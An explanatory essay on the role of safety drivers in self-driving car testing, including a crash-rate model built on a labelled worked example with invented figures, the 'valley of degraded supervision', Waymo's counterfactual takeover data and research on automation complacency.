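# Safety drivers as the last line of defence for a system still under test

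## What is a safety driver, and what does it mean to call one redundant?

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving test vehicle, watches the automation drive, and takes over when it fails. Developers employ safety drivers because simulators and closed tracks do not reproduce every situation found on public streets, and software under test may still make mistakes that hurt someone. US accident investigators call safety drivers "vehicle operators", and the term in industry standards is "fallback test driver". Many people first heard of the job in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

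Developers and safety engineers disagree about the safety driver's role. Some treat the driver as a backup in case a working system makes a mistake. Others hold that only the driver makes the test safe until someone has shown that the system works. The word "redundant" obscures this disagreement because it has two meanings.

### What the job consists of

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, describes the safety driver's role in *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). It gives the driver a single responsibility, the safe operation of the vehicle whenever the automation has control. To fulfil it, the driver must anticipate failures and control the vehicle if one happens. The driver must be able to brake, accelerate, steer and change gear from inside the car.

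In 2018, safety drivers typically worked in pairs, according to Axios in *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*. One sat at the wheel with fingers cupped lightly round it and a foot hovering over the pedals, while the other sat alongside with a laptop and monitored the computing system. They swapped often, and companies usually limited a stint at the wheel to about two hours.

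A report by the journalist Jim Park on two developers of self-driving trucks, TuSimple and Waymo Via, reposted by Advanced Fleet Management Consulting, describes how the driver and technician catch errors together. The technician sits in the right seat, watches the software's picture of the road on a screen, and calls out what it shows. "Left corner pocket", for example, means that a vehicle is at the truck's left rear corner. The driver checks the mirror and confirms. If the driver's view doesn't match the screen, or if either person is unhappy with what they see, one of them says "disengage" and the driver takes manual control. Much of the driver's effort goes into prediction. Jon Rainwater, who trained test drivers for Waymo, told Park that he constantly guesses the truck's next move and checks his guess against the move the technician announces.

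The hard part is deciding when to intervene. Rainwater gave the example of a car coming up fast from behind. His instinct might be to brake and give it room, but the purpose of the drive is to learn how the automation will respond, so he grips the wheel softly, covers the brake and waits. Waiting produces test data but leaves him less time to act. Argo AI, then developing self-driving technology for Ford, had a "no heroes" policy on this. Its president, Peter Rander, warned in the Axios article against letting the car get too close to trouble before stepping in.

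Waymo asked Park to write "test driver" instead of "safety driver", saying that the term covers more of what these people do. That is a fair description of their working day, since they also brief engineers, inspect sensors and run scenarios on a track. But the technician has no steering wheel, so only the driver can step in at the last moment to prevent a crash.

### Monitors, remote staff and customers

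Several other people look after automated cars, and news reports often mix them up with safety drivers.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person can do | Who has to notice the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driver's seat of a test vehicle | Steer, brake, accelerate | The person |
| Safety monitor | In a robotaxi, often the passenger seat | Stop the car or call for help, sometimes nothing more | The person |
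| Teleoperator | A remote site | Drive the car over a data link | The person, while driving |
| Remote assistant | A remote site | Answer questions or send instructions to the software | Usually the software |
| Customer using supervised driver assistance | Driver's seat of their own car | Steer, brake, accelerate | The person |

The last column matters most for safety. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, distinguishes supervisors, who must spot trouble unprompted, from deciders, who wait for the software to request a decision. A decider therefore offers no protection against a failure that the software has not detected. For example, if the car does not register a pedestrian, it will not request a decision about one.

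Remote staff may drive a vehicle or only assist it. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) illustrates the difference with a passing manoeuvre. A remote employee who steers the vehicle through the manoeuvre is driving, while one who sends instructions that the vehicle carries out by itself is only assisting. According to Koopman, the robotaxi industry holds that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety. He rejects this because the software requests help only when it cannot resolve something alone, and a wrong answer about the colour of a traffic light can cause a crash.

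What a safety driver can do depends on where they sit, as Tesla's Robotaxi service shows. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says Tesla will take Safety Drivers out of Robotaxi* reported that in 2025 Tesla placed employees in the front passenger seat for city rides in Austin, and in the driver's seat for highway trips there and for all rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. Employees in the passenger seat could press a button to stop the car. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* pointed out that they could do nothing else unless they got out, sometimes in the middle of the road, and moved to the driver's seat. A stop button deals with many errors at low speed, but it cannot steer round a hazard or move the car out of the path of a truck, and stopping on a highway is itself dangerous. When Tesla added highways in September 2025, it moved the employees behind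 the wheel for those trips, where they had full controls and were doing a safety driver's job, whatever their title. Tesla called the move "self-imposed" and "cautious" in a statement quoted by ArenaEV.

A customer driving a Level 2 car has the same controls as a safety driver and the same duty to watch. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a human driver supervising a system that controls both speed and steering. But the customer has usually had no special training and has no technician calling out what the software has detected. Koopman also warns that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to obscure whether a car has this kind of system or a driverless one.

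### Prototype or product

"Level 2" comes from the 0-to-5 scale maintained by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, and the human does everything else, including watching the road. At Level 3, the software does the whole driving task but may prompt the human to take over. At Level 4, it does the whole task within set conditions, such as one city in dry weather, and must handle problems even if no human responds.

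To an onlooker, a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver looks the same as a Level 2 car with a customer, because in both the software steers and a human watches. They differ in what the builder intends the system to do. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) assigns roles by the system's design, not by how well anyone performs them, so a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Regulators have to apply the same reasoning to unfinished systems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2025) proposed that the term "autonomous test vehicle" should include a vehicle designed with the goal of operating at Levels 3 to 5, even if it does not yet do so.

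A system's automation level describes what its developer intends it to do. A prototype that makes a dangerous mistake every few miles can still be Level 4, and its developer can truthfully say it is built to need no driver. We cannot determine from the level whether the prototype needs a driver today.

### Spare or surplus

In engineering, a redundant part is a spare worth keeping because it can do the job alone if another part fails. In ordinary speech, redundant means no longer needed, which is a reason to get rid of something. British employers, for example, make workers redundant when they abolish their jobs.

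A skydiver's reserve parachute is redundant in the engineering sense because it can bring the jumper down by itself if the main canopy fails. This is layered defence, in which a fault causes injury only if several barriers all fail on the same occasion. The benefit depends on independence, meaning that whatever makes one barrier fail doesn't affect the others. If each canopy fails once in a thousand jumps, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together about once in a million jumps. If the same careless person packed both, they will tend to fail on the same jump, and much of that benefit is lost. The harness has no backup. It is a single point of failure because both canopies hang from it, so a working reserve is no use if it tears.

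Now suppose the main canopy is an experimental design that nobody has shown to work. The jumper still opens it first and still calls the other one the reserve, but the order in which they open doesn't determine which one the jumper's life depends on. Similarly, a safety driver isn't less important than the software just because the driver acts second, after the software has made a mistake.

Calling the driver "a redundant backup" invites the conclusion that the driver is unnecessary. In the engineering sense, the phrase means that the human and the automation could each do the job without the other. The human plausibly could, having a licence and a steering wheel, but the test programme exists to find out whether the automation could. A listener who accepts that the human could drive alone, and then hears "redundant" in its everyday sense, has accepted without evidence that the automation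 could too. Strictly, the automation has the better claim to be called redundant, because a prototype with its automation switched off is still an ordinary car with a trained driver.

A person who is watching may take longer to react than a person who is driving. The safety driver and the software are also not fully independent. The driver's commands have to pass through a vehicle that the software is also controlling, and the driver can become less attentive when the software performs well for a long time. It is therefore possible that neither the software nor the supervising driver would be safe enough alone.

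### The two positions

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, took the first position in a September 2025 post, writing that the safety driver was "just there for the first few months to be extra safe" (quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxis to Lose Safety Drivers by End of 2025, Says Musk*, 2025). On this view, the automation is the main defence, and the human adds a safety margin that becomes unnecessary once the system matures.

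There is a serious case for calling the safety driver redundant. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends evaluating the automation's behaviour and reliability through component tests, simulation and track work before anyone drives it in traffic, so a responsible developer's software should reach public roads with some evidence behind it. People are also poor at paying attention to a task they are not performing, and Axios reported that many companies concluded from this that full autonomy was the safest approach. On this argument, removing a safety driver who catches few errors adds little risk.

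That last step proves less than it seems to, because evidence that humans supervise badly shows only that the human layer is weak. It doesn't show that the software is any better, and a prototype with a weak supervisor may be a dangerous vehicle.

Koopman, then at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the second position in his essay *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing* (2018), two weeks after the Tempe crash. He argued that the Uber car was a test vehicle with unproven systems and that the safety driver was there to keep its failures from doing harm, so the question was why the driver had not prevented the collision, whatever the software did. He thought it was not enough to blame the driver, because engineers had known for decades that a lone supervisor with no check on attention "is asking for trouble". He wanted developers to explain, before testing, how they would keep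 the driver attentive, leave the driver enough time to react, and make sure that the vehicle obeys the driver. He asked only that the car and its safety driver together be as good as one person driving an ordinary car.

Koopman wrote in that essay that whether the autonomy fails "doesn't enter into it", except that it has to get out of the way. This was too strong, and he later put the point more carefully. Road testing, according to a post on Safe Autonomy (2019), "relies upon imperfect human responses to provide safety". Some of those responses will be late or wrong, so the frequency of software failures must affect how many people get hurt. An unfinished system does handle most road situations correctly, but under the second position a developer may not count this as protection before anyone has measured how much it provides.

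The federal government has endorsed both positions, for different stages of development. *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, the U.S. Department of Transportation's guidance from October 2018, describes three stages. In early road testing, safety drivers are the "main risk mitigation mechanism", and their vigilance and skill are critical. In expanded testing, once the developer has validated the software as generally complete and put most of its fallback functions in place, the department expects the drivers to be the "secondary" risk mitigation strategy. In deployment, the only stage in which members of the public ride, the drivers' role is limited and "may eventually be eliminated".

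On this account Musk and Koopman could both be right, about different cars. But the Department of Transportation sets no benchmark for moving between stages and says the decision is best left to the developer. A company can therefore reclassify its safety driver from main safeguard to secondary one by announcing that it has reached the next stage. The Department's guidance asks developers to manage the risk, but no outsider has to examine the evidence before the company makes that change.

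A plainer test, which does not depend on the developer's account of its own progress, is whether the same car, with the same software and on the same roads, would be acceptably safe without the human. If it would, the human is a redundant safeguard; otherwise, the human is the primary safeguard, however rarely they touch the wheel. This should be established from evidence before anyone removes the driver. A customer's Level 2 car fails the test by design, because it needs someone to watch the road. A driverless taxi with a remote assistant passes only if the car can stay safe by itself while it waits for the assistant to respond. Nobody yet knows whether a prototype would pass, and until somebody does, the developer has to plan as though it would fail.

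## When is the human a spare safeguard, and when the main one?

Whether a test car would be safe enough without its driver depends on how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how many of those mistakes the driver catches. A car can therefore become more dangerous to test even as its software improves.

The critical failure rate, f, is how often per mile the automation does something that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. The miss rate, m, is the share of those failures that the human does not correct in time. If the software fails once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one failure in ten, the car crashes f × m times per mile, or once every 10,000 miles. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, analyse the human and the car as one combined system in this way, and count f × m as part of its total failure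 rate.

It is only part of the total because drivers also cause crashes. A driver may take over when the software was coping well and steer into something. Let c be the rate of these crashes, again per mile. Then:

Crashes per mile with a human aboard = (f × m) + c

Crashes per mile without a human = f

Both lines leave out crashes that neither the software nor the driver could prevent, such as when another car rear-ends the test car while it waits at a red light.

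Testing needs a safety target. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, estimated that ordinary human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, one injury crash every 2 million and one death every 80 million. He argued that if a test car and its safety driver together do at least that well, the test exposes the public to no more danger than pizza delivery does. Koopman called for much the same standard in a 2018 essay, though Templeton is more optimistic about meeting it.

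The human is a spare safeguard when f alone meets the target, and the main one when the car meets it only with the human aboard. If the car misses the target either way, it should not be on a public road.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a test programme has a target of one crash per 500,000 miles, or two per million, and its drivers never cause a crash themselves (c = 0).

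| Stage | Critical failures per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles with the driver | Crashes per million miles without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype (f = 1/1,000) | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Middle stage (f = 1/20,000) | 50 | 1 in 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Mature system (f = 1/1,000,000) | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The early prototype drives badly, but the human catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous mistakes, so the car crashes only once in a million miles, which comfortably meets the target. The human is the main safeguard, because the car would crash a thousand times as often without one.

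At the middle stage the software is twenty times better than the early prototype's, but the driver now misses one failure in ten. As a result, the car crashes once in 200,000 miles, which is five times as often as the prototype and doesn't meet the target. Safety still depends on the driver, who is no longer good enough. The developer has to reduce the driver's miss rate, m, or stop testing on public roads.

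The mature system would crash once in a million miles by itself, which meets the target. Its driver misses half of all failures, by far the worst record in the table, but still cuts the crash rate to one in 2 million miles. Because the system is acceptable without this driver, the human is redundant in the engineering sense, and this is the only driver in the table the developer could safely remove.

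Dividing the target crash rate by the failure rate f gives the highest miss rate m that still meets the target. The early prototype needs a driver who misses no more than one failure in 500. At the middle stage one in 25 is enough, and with the mature system any miss rate is acceptable. Better software therefore lets the driver miss a larger share of failures, but the crash rate falls only if m rises by a smaller factor than f falls. Between the early and middle stages, f fell to a twentieth while m rose a hundredfold, so crashes became five times as frequent.

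### When the driver adds risk

Suppose drivers in the mature programme cause one crash per million miles by taking over when they shouldn't (c = 1/1,000,000). With the driver aboard, the car has 1.5 crashes per million miles; the driver fails to prevent 0.5 of these and causes the other 1. Without the driver, it has 1. Both rates meet the target, but removing the driver lowers the risk by a third.

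The driver does net harm whenever c is greater than f × (1 − m), the rate of crashes that the driver prevents. In the early prototype, the driver prevents 999 crashes per million miles and causes only one. With the mature system, the driver prevents only half a crash over the same distance, so even if the driver's own error rate stays the same, the software's improvement alone is enough to make the driver a net harm.

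Engineers who build monitors, software that checks other software, have met the same problem. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures a monitor's "safety gain" by comparing the system with and without it, and this gain can be negative. The paper scores the remaining hazard and the loss of availability separately. For a safety driver, that loss would include test runs cut short by needless takeovers.

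A crash in Mountain View, California, in October 2018 shows how a driver can add risk. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), its car was driving itself at about 21 mph when a car on its left began to change lanes to get round a box truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started moving into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the Waymo car collided at the car's right rear corner, and the motorcyclist reported injuries.

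Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) acknowledged that the driver had not seen the motorcycle, and reported that the software had been tracking it. In the company's simulation of the same event with the software in charge, the car slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. This is a company's claim about its own product and rests on a simulation, but the explanation is believable because a person who takes over in a hurry tends to look at the threat and has little time to check behind. The crash shows that c is not always zero, though a single case is not enough to estimate its value.

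Developers cannot choose m and c separately. A driver who takes over at the first doubt will miss fewer failures but make more needless takeovers than one who holds back. Argo AI's "no heroes" policy favoured early takeovers, which makes good sense when a car fails often but less sense when it hardly ever does.

### Why the miss rate rises as the software improves

Because m depends partly on f, a single measurement of m is not enough to predict how crashes will fall as engineers reduce f. Suppose a driver covers 1,000 miles a week. The driver has to deal with a critical failure about once a week in the early prototype, every twenty weeks at the middle stage, and about once in nineteen years with the mature system.

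People who watch a machine that nearly always works come to expect it to work, and they monitor it less well. Psychologists have studied this effect, called automation complacency, for decades. Koopman gives the example of a hypothetical car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. Its supervisor will be ready to brake at every sign if the car stops at only half of them, but Koopman finds it hard to believe that any supervisor will be ready when the car stops at 999 in a row and then runs the thousandth.

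One critical failure a week may not be enough to keep anybody alert, so the early driver's miss rate in the table is optimistic. A car early in testing probably also makes many harmless mistakes, such as hesitating at a junction or braking for a shadow, which remind the driver to keep watching. As engineers fix these mistakes, the driver gets fewer reminders, even if the dangerous failures remain.

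The miss rate can also rise even if the driver stays just as attentive. Suppose a car has 100 critical failures per million miles, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are hard to spot. The driver misses one in a hundred of the obvious failures and nine in ten of the hard ones, which results in 9.9 crashes and a miss rate of about 10%. Engineers then fix all the obvious failures. The failure rate drops by 90%, but the miss rate rises to 90%, so crashes only fall from 9.9 to 9 per million miles.

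Automatic monitors have the same weakness. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) experimented with a simple simulated vehicle and found that training the driving software could make a separate error checker less effective. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens on real roads, but machines don't get bored, so boredom can't be the only reason a safeguard weakens as the system it guards improves.

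### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk describe five regions of supervisability, which is how well a person can catch a system's failures, given their kind and frequency. At one end, the car does something dangerous every few seconds. They assume nobody would take such a car onto a public road, and a supervisor put in charge of one should end the test.

A somewhat better car drives well most of the time but fails fairly often. Its driver tends to stay alert because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main risks are that the driver responds badly or eventually gets tired.

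When failures become infrequent, the driver may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, but the car still fails often enough to put people in serious danger. Koopman and Osyk call this range of failure rates the "valley of degraded supervision" and consider it the most dangerous for road testing.

Beyond the valley, the car fails so rarely that it is almost safe enough by itself, and it detects most failures and warns the driver in time. Even a fairly disengaged driver may be adequate there. At the far end, the car is believed to almost never fail, and the driver is aboard in case that belief is wrong.

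Koopman and Osyk illustrate the argument with two sets of curves. If the car's failures are relatively easy to supervise, the driver and car together remain safe enough throughout development. If they are harder to supervise, the car passes through a period in which it is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. The curves are hypothetical, so they don't establish how much less safe the car would be, or at what failure rate a particular developer would enter that period.

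From this, Koopman and Osyk conclude that supervision must become stricter as a prototype goes from immature to moderately good, and can ease only when the software by itself approaches the safety of a human driver. The arithmetic lets a better car have a less reliable supervisor, but in the invented programme the driver becomes less reliable than it allows. The acceptable miss rate rises from one in 500 to one in 25, while the driver's actual miss rate reaches one in 10. Keeping it at one in 25 when the driver meets a critical failure twice a year may take more effort than keeping it at one in 500 when the driver is constantly busy. A developer might need shorter shifts, a second person in the car or a camera that checks where the driver is looking.

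Under the US Department of Transportation's three-stage guidance, by contrast, drivers become the secondary safeguard during expanded testing, which could easily be when the car enters the valley.

Templeton also suggested that there might be a "valley of danger", in which a car still needs supervision but is good enough to make professional drivers complacent. He compared such a car with cruise control, which keeps drivers alert because it needs adjusting every few miles. He concluded from this that no system is too poor to test with a safety driver, but that goes too far. Cruise control is safe to supervise because its limits are familiar and it cannot steer the car off the road. A prototype that steered off the road every few seconds would keep its driver just as alert but could still kill someone.

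### Failures that an alert driver cannot catch

Even an attentive driver will respond too late to some failures. Koopman gives sudden swerves, sudden strong acceleration and unexpected hard braking as examples, and regards them as design defects that nobody should blame on the driver. If a six-foot-wide car in the middle of a twelve-foot lane veers sideways at six feet per second, it crosses the line in half a second. A person takes a fraction of a second to respond at best, and longer when surprised.

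If one critical failure in 100 happens too fast for any human to catch, the miss rate m cannot be lower than one in 100, however well the developer selects and trains its drivers. The early prototype in the example needs a miss rate of one in 500 or better, so it could not meet its target with any driver.

Other failures are slow but hard to see. When a car fails to detect a stopped truck, nothing looks unusual until the point where the car would normally brake. At 40 mph, software that brakes gently would start about 210 feet from the truck, while a hard stop takes about 75 feet. That leaves the driver 135 feet, or about 2.3 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing and get to the brake. If the software usually brakes late and firmly, starting about 105 feet away, the driver has only half a second.

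The developer can give the driver more time by making the car brake early and gently during tests, even if the software's detection doesn't improve. This is one way to lower m without relying on the driver's willpower. It is better than having the driver brake before the software normally would, which would spoil the test and add needless takeovers.

### When the driver and the software fail together

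Because m is the share of actual critical failures that the driver misses, f × m is correct by definition. But it is a mistake to estimate m from a different measure, such as the share of time drivers spend looking away from the road. Drivers who look away 2% of the time would miss 2% of failures only if looking away were unrelated to when the software fails and looking at the road were enough to prevent a crash.

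Templeton thought the errors of the car and the driver "should be reasonably independent" and might even offset each other. Software is more likely to struggle in a complicated situation, such as a busy junction, and a driver is more likely to pay attention there. This is a good argument about places that look difficult to a human, but it doesn't cover an empty road on a clear night, where the driver relaxes and the software can still fail to recognise something. Some conditions are also hard for both, such as low sun, which can blind a driver and a camera at the same moment.

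The link becomes stronger when the driver relies on the software for information. A screen may show the driver what the car has detected, and an alarm may sound when something is in the way. If the alarm uses the same detection software as the brakes, a pedestrian the software misses will trigger neither. A driver who has learned to wait for the alarm then fails for the same reason as the car. Templeton saw this danger even with a separate collision detector, because a driver may look away expecting it to beep.

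Medicine has a similar problem with computer aids. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied people who read X-ray films for signs of cancer with help from a computer. They treated the reader and the computer as one system. Its dependability often relies on the two being different as well as on there being two, because a second reader adds little if both miss the same tumours.

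A truck driver who checks the technician's call-outs from the screen against the mirrors keeps a separate view of the road and can notice when the two disagree. The driver loses that separate view by glancing at the screen to find out whether the road is clear.

### Measuring a real test programme

To find out whether the driver is the spare safeguard or the main one in a real car, a developer needs f, m and c for that car on the roads where it is being tested. This requires estimating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Counting takeovers isn't enough, because drivers take over for many reasons and most takeovers prevent nothing.

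Waymo published the results of such an exercise in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper covers 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, plus 65,000 miles without them. For each takeover, Waymo gave the software the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data and simulated what the car would have done next. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, Waymo ran a further simulation in which that road user could brake or swerve as a person might. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so a developer that treated every takeover as a critical failure would overestimate f at least a thousandfold.

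With operators aboard, the cars had 19 actual contacts, or about one every 320,000 miles. The simulations imply that there would have been 46, or about one every 130,000 miles, if the operators had never intervened, so the operators appear to have prevented more than half. At least 13 of the actual contacts were other vehicles hitting the Waymo from behind, which a supervisor can seldom prevent, so m can't be taken as 19 out of 46. These rates also can't be compared with the target of one police-reported crash in 500,000 miles, because they include bumps at under 2 mph and a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

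Schwall and colleagues warn that the simulations are informative but not definitive. A real driver might have reacted better or worse than the simulated one, and their model allowed only one response to each situation. They also note that 6.1 million miles is too little to say much about how often severe crashes would occur. This matters because a safety driver could be redundant for minor collisions and still be the main safeguard against fatal ones, which human drivers have once every 80 million miles by Templeton's benchmark.

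Schwall and colleagues take the opposite view to Koopman and Osyk on attention. They expect trained operators to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers because operators don't have to steer or plan a route and can concentrate on being ready to intervene. Waymo selected these operators for their driving records, restricted their use of phones and monitored them for drowsiness, so they may well have been good. But Schwall and colleagues give no measured miss rate to support their expectation. Their data also can't show how often operators would miss some of the worst failures, because there were none to catch. The cars did not leave the road, hit a fixed object or strike a pedestrian, either in reality or in simulation.

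This difficulty grows as the software improves. By a common statistical rule, if something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. To show that drivers of the early prototype miss no more than one failure in 500, the developer would need them to catch 1,500 in a row, which would take 1.5 million miles. At the middle stage they would need to catch only 75 in a row, but those failures are twenty times rarer, so this would also take 1.5 million miles. In effect, the developer would have to drive that far without a crash to prove that the car and driver are safe, using software that it wants to keep changing.

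Templeton proposed testing drivers on the road or in simulators to find out how often they miss an incident. Rather than wait for real failures, a developer could stage hundreds in a few weeks and record how quickly drivers respond to each kind. The tests would have to include fast and hidden failures, with long uneventful stretches between them. Even then, drivers who know they are being tested will expect something to go wrong, so they will probably do better than in ordinary driving.

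## How well do people watch a system that rarely fails?

Most research on the miss rate has studied people who are not safety drivers, such as adults at a simulated flight console, drivers on a test track and owners of Level 2 cars. It shows that people can miss a large share of a system's failures once they have come to rely on it, sometimes while looking straight at the hazard. It is less clear how much this depends on the failures being rare.

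### The operator's job after automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. This usually includes monitoring the automation, so a person has to check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person. Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft.

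Citing Mackworth's laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens "for more than about half an hour". She added that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

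The half-hour limit is much shorter than the two-hour stints that were usual for safety drivers in 2018. It may not apply exactly to driving, since a city street is busier than a laboratory display. But when the software is working, most of what moves on a street requires no action from the safety driver, and an event that does may not happen for weeks.

An operator who notices a failure then has to take over. Manual skills fade without use, and an operator who has only been watching knows less about the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In a sudden takeover, the operator has to act on much less information. A test driver who constantly predicts the vehicle's next move, as Jon Rainwater did, keeps some of this knowledge up to date.

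Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A car that steered against a slowly deflating tyre, for example, would hide the problem from its driver. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought that a failure that gives no warning and leaves only seconds to respond needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

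Her essay draws on other people's research and on industrial experience, and reports no new experiment. It explains why m might be high but does not estimate it.

### Catching failures in a flight simulation

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the effect in two experiments that tested 40 people on a computer flight simulation, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described a similar experiment in detail.

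In the 1992 experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at one screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a computer that watched four meters for abnormal readings. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer caught one, it turned on a red light and fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the abnormal reading and press a key.

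For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed the same while the automation was running. In each block, the computer caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions, leaving two for the person, or nine, leaving seven. For the other half, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

Both groups caught failures about equally well at the start. People whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the failures left to them, while detection stayed low among people whose computer had constant reliability. The researchers then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. In the 1993 paper, the difference between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

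This experiment is the classic evidence for automation complacency, but it supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. Within the constant group, whether the computer missed two failures per block or seven made no significant difference. People became complacent about a machine that behaved consistently, even when it performed poorly. With only six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and both levels were far below the reliability of a modern test car. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

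The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that m rises steadily as f falls. It also suggests that a prototype whose software changes often might keep its driver more alert than a finished product would. But a test car's reliability changes over weeks, not every ten minutes, and the developer intends most of the changes to be improvements.

Another of the 1993 results favours the safety driver. When watching the meters was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and whether reliability was constant or variable no longer mattered. In the three-task version, the experimenters had told people to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, so neglecting the meters, which a computer seemed to be handling, was a fairly sensible way to divide limited attention.

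In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey wrote that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They reported that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

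A safety driver who only watches the road is closer to the single-task condition, where people did well, while one who also has to label events on a tablet or answer an engineer's questions is closer to the three-task condition. But people with a single task can still become less alert over time. Drivers monitoring a simulated partly automated car got worse at detecting hazards over a 40-minute drive, and they found the work demanding and stressful.

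### Looking at the hazard and still hitting it

So far a miss has meant that the person didn't notice something. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues showed that noticing isn't enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. It followed another vehicle without trouble for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to act to avoid.

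Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. With so few drivers, the true rate for people like them could be from about 19% to 39%. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation by one of the paper's authors, who works at Volvo Cars, gives the same counts.

The researchers had explained the system's limits to these drivers and told them that they were responsible for supervising it. The car's reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but some drivers still crashed.

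Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the stationary car but expects the automation to deal with it, as it has dealt with everything else for the past half hour. By the time it is clear that the automation won't respond, the driver may be too close to avoid a crash. The driver therefore has to understand that they need to act, and their gaze and hand position can't show whether they do. A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road would have rated these people as attentive.

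The 28% miss rate covers only one of the kinds of failure a test car might have. The experimenters chose a situation that gives drivers little warning. They also counted collisions with the bag and the car together, and some drivers may have thought a bag was harmless to run over. Even so, these drivers missed more than one failure in four, while the middle-stage test programme in the earlier example needed a driver who missed no more than one in 25.

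The experiment also measured how people respond to a first failure. Someone who has just seen the car fail to respond to a stationary vehicle will probably brake for the next one. Experienced safety drivers should therefore do better than the people on the track, at least with failures they have seen before. But new software can fail in new ways, so even experienced drivers keep encountering failures for the first time.

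### When the car steers towards a motorcycle

A safety driver, unlike the buyer of a finished car, knows that the software is a prototype. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put people in a similar position in a simulator experiment, reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*. They told participants that the system was "still in development", that it might cause collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

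Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane rural road. They had a steering wheel but no pedals, and the speed was fixed at 50 km/h. Each person did one manual run and then eight automated runs. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider, and would have hit the motorcycle unless the person steered away.

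George and colleagues compared two ways for a person and an automated system to share the steering. In traded control, the automation steered until the person pushed on the wheel hard enough, then gave up the steering completely. The person's role in this setup is close to a safety driver's. In haptic shared control, both applied force to the wheel the whole time, so the person could feel what the car was about to do and keep correcting it.

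People reacted much faster under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and stayed somewhat further from a collision. This fits the view that steering keeps people readier to act than watching does. Shared control would be difficult to use on a test drive, because a driver who is always nudging the wheel changes the behaviour the engineers want to observe.

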